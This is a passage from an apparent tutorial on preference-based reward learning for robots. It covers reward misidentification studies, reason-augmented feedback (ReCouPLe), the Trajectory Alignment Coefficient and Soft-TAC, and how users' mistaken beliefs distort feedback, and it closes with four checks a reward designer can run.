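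Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this kind of failure in three simulated tasks. They fitted each reward to 52,326 comparisons from a simulated teacher, then trained policies on that reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
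| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give a higher reward to a smaller signed difference in position between spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance. If the difference is 10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth and 0 when it is at the mouth, it is −10 when the spoon is 10 cm behind, so that position gets a higher reward than reaching the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and sometimes behind it.

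The researchers also checked whether the reward or the training was at fault. On the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 124. Training had therefore succeeded in optimizing the learned reward, and the reward itself was wrong. A designer without the true reward can make the same check by comparing the trained policy's score with that of a good demonstration.

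A policy can also pick up the wrong cue even when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of going for the coin.

Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training the policy. If someone had been answering questions during training, as in the 2017 loop, they would probably have rejected the first clip of a spoon behind a patient's head. But more comparisons of the original runs might not have helped, since few of those runs showed this behaviour.

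### Using the user's reasons

A user who says why they chose a run can rule out some of these cues. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red, the small one is blue, and the user prefers the large one, so a reward model can fit every answer using colour alone.

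The ReCouPLe method uses a language model to turn a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in a high-dimensional space. A neural network places each run in the same space. ReCouPLe then splits a run's reward into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder. It trains the first part to predict the user's choice. In the stricter of its two versions, it also pushes the remainders of the two compared runs to be equal.

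For example, suppose the large red box scores 3 for size and 2 for colour, and the small blue one scores 1 and 0. The totals are 5 and 1, so the model correctly predicts that the user prefers the large red box. If the boxes swap colours, both totals are 3, and the model predicts no preference. ReCouPLe penalises the 2-point difference between the original colour scores. Once training has removed that difference, the large box wins by 3 to 1 whatever its colour.

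The researchers tested this on simulated robot arms with two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. The researchers swapped these colours for one test, swapped the background colours for another, and used a new task for a third. The table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair of runs correctly. For ReCouPLe, it shows the better of the two versions.

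| Test | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the larger cube, trained on two tasks | 60% | 82% |
| The same from camera images | 17% | 71% |
| The same from camera images, trained on four tasks | 53% | 96% |
| Pushing an object, backgrounds swapped | 37% | 79% |
| A new task, picking and placing | 55% | 66% |

An accuracy of 17% is much worse than guessing, so the model had learned to follow colour. Training on four tasks instead of two raised accuracy to 53% without any reasons, probably because colour and size went together in different ways across the tasks. Some of ReCouPLe's success may therefore depend on this variety. Reasons also didn't always help. When the researchers trained on four tasks without images, accuracy on pulling the larger cube was 91% without reasons and 87% with them.

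A user may not need to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, ReCouPLe's accuracy on the task of picking up the larger cube was 78%, compared with 54% for an ordinary model trained on that task alone. But programs generated all the reasons, and those for the cube task were always correct. If a real user gave a mistaken reason, ReCouPLe would train the reward to depend on the wrong feature.

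### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

For the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, mentioned earlier, the user ranks several runs. A program then ranks the same runs by their total reward and compares the two rankings pair by pair:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the user's ranking. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete reversal. Here is an example with four coffee runs.

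| Run | User's rank | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 1 | −8 |
| Direct run | 2 | −9 |
| Arm stays still | 3 | −12 |
| Arm spills coffee on the laptop | 4 | −11 |

The reward ranks five of the six pairs as the user does but puts spilling above staying still, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If both of those runs scored −12, the pair would count as a tie and the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

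The coefficient doesn't require a known true reward. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change it, and neither does potential shaping if the runs share the same starting conditions. But it counts every reversed pair equally. Reversing the detour and the direct run would also give 0.67, although most users would mind that far less than a spill. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the share of matching pairs, minus one, so 0.67 means 83% agreement. Like held-out comparisons, it can therefore miss a wrong cue unless the runs are varied enough to expose it.

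*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* suggests collecting varied runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, the coefficient from 12 runs closely tracked the one from 1,200. The researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for this task. Participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw each reward's coefficient. They also reported less mental effort with the coefficient. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's own success measure, and the study didn't count the time a real person would need to rank the runs.

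*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* also tested a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. One of the researchers had supplied the preferences by watching pairs of clips. All participants saw how their reward scored each run, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small and results varied widely within them. Tuning was slow in both groups, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

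The same researchers therefore turned the coefficient into a training objective called Soft-TAC. It replaces each pair's count with tanh(αD), where D is the preferred run's reward minus the other's and α sets how sharply the score responds to D. Training maximises the average of these scores. The original counts don't work for gradual training because a small change to the reward usually leaves them all unchanged.

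Soft-TAC gives surprising answers much less weight than the usual cross-entropy loss does. If the reward model scores the run the user rejected 5 points above the one they chose, the gradient from that answer has a magnitude of 0.99 under cross-entropy but only about 0.0002 under Soft-TAC with α = 1. This limits the damage from a mistaken keypress, but it could also keep the model from learning from a correct answer that expresses an unusual wish.

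With human preferences, none of the differences between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy was statistically significant. Soft-TAC's policies landed on the pad 70% of the time in Lunar Lander, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, and its results on two simulated robots were similar or somewhat better. The gain was clearer in Gran Turismo 7, where the average lap took 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with cross-entropy. But lap times determined the preferences in that test, so it provides little evidence about learning from people.

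### When the user misunderstands the system

A user's answers depend on what they think will happen as well as on what they want. Suppose a robot can take 8 steps along the edge of a hole or 14 steps around it. Each step subtracts 1 point and a fall subtracts 100. On stable ground the short path is better, because it scores −8 and the long path scores −14. A user who believes there is a 10% chance of falling will value the short path at about −18 and choose the long one. If the program assumes that the user knows the ground is stable, it may wrongly infer that they prefer longer paths.

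In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested whether such beliefs change people's feedback. In their randomised trial, 211 people, mostly students, helped an elf plan a path to a cookie across a grid with holes. Everyone had the same goal, but some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. Participants gave feedback by choosing between two paths, dragging points on a planned path, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan. They never saw the elf carry out a plan.

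People who read that the ground was slippery rated the risk of falling higher, and their feedback favoured paths further from the holes. The total shift in feedback was about one standard deviation, whether the pictures showed grass or ice. The researchers attribute roughly a third to a half of that shift to the higher risk ratings. They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't solve the problem.

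The instructions were deliberately extreme, and some participants may just have done what they thought the researchers expected. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the beliefs, so the evidence that the instructions changed feedback is stronger than the evidence about why. They didn't train a reward on the answers, but doing so could teach a program the wrong reward. For example, if the user hasn't noticed that the coffee cup has a lid, the program may learn a large penalty for tilt and later send the arm closer to a person to keep the cup upright.

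### Four checks in order

The first check is the test on held-out answers described earlier, because it takes little effort and needs no trained policy. It can detect a reward model that has memorised its training answers or had too few of them. If the test includes whole runs of different lengths, it can also detect a wrong constant. It misses cues present in all the recorded runs. It also misses a user's misunderstanding, which affects the test answers as much as the training answers.

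Next, the designer should change the setting and ask for new comparisons. Moving the plant next to the laptop shows whether the reward depends on the plant, and changing one object at a time makes the cause easier to identify. Inverse reward design uses the same reasoning, treating a reward as weak evidence about situations its designer didn't consider. This check still can't show whether the reward depends on a cue that nobody thinks to change.

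Then the designer should train a policy and watch it. Training searches for the behaviour that scores highest, so it can find failures that nobody anticipated, such as the spoon behind the patient's head or an arm that circles forever. If the behaviour is bad, the designer can compare its score with that of a good demonstration. The reward is wrong if the bad behaviour scores higher, while a lower score suggests that training failed to find the best behaviour.

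People who judge a robot by watching a video can't see what the video leaves out, and BIRD's raters often judged assistive robots too favourably for this reason. Viewers can also miss rare failures. If a policy spills the coffee once in 100 runs, someone who watches 20 runs has an 82% chance of seeing no spill. They would have to watch about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Finally, the designer should ask the user again, this time to compare the policy's runs with some alternatives and to say what they think would have happened on the path the robot avoided. If they say the coffee would have spilled, the designer can show them the lid and repeat the comparison. This check can catch false beliefs, missing features and changes of mind. It won't catch a harm the user can't see, and Shaheen and colleagues warn that beliefs about risk often survive contrary evidence. If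 the new answers change the reward, the designer has to repeat the earlier checks, because fixing one behaviour can break another.
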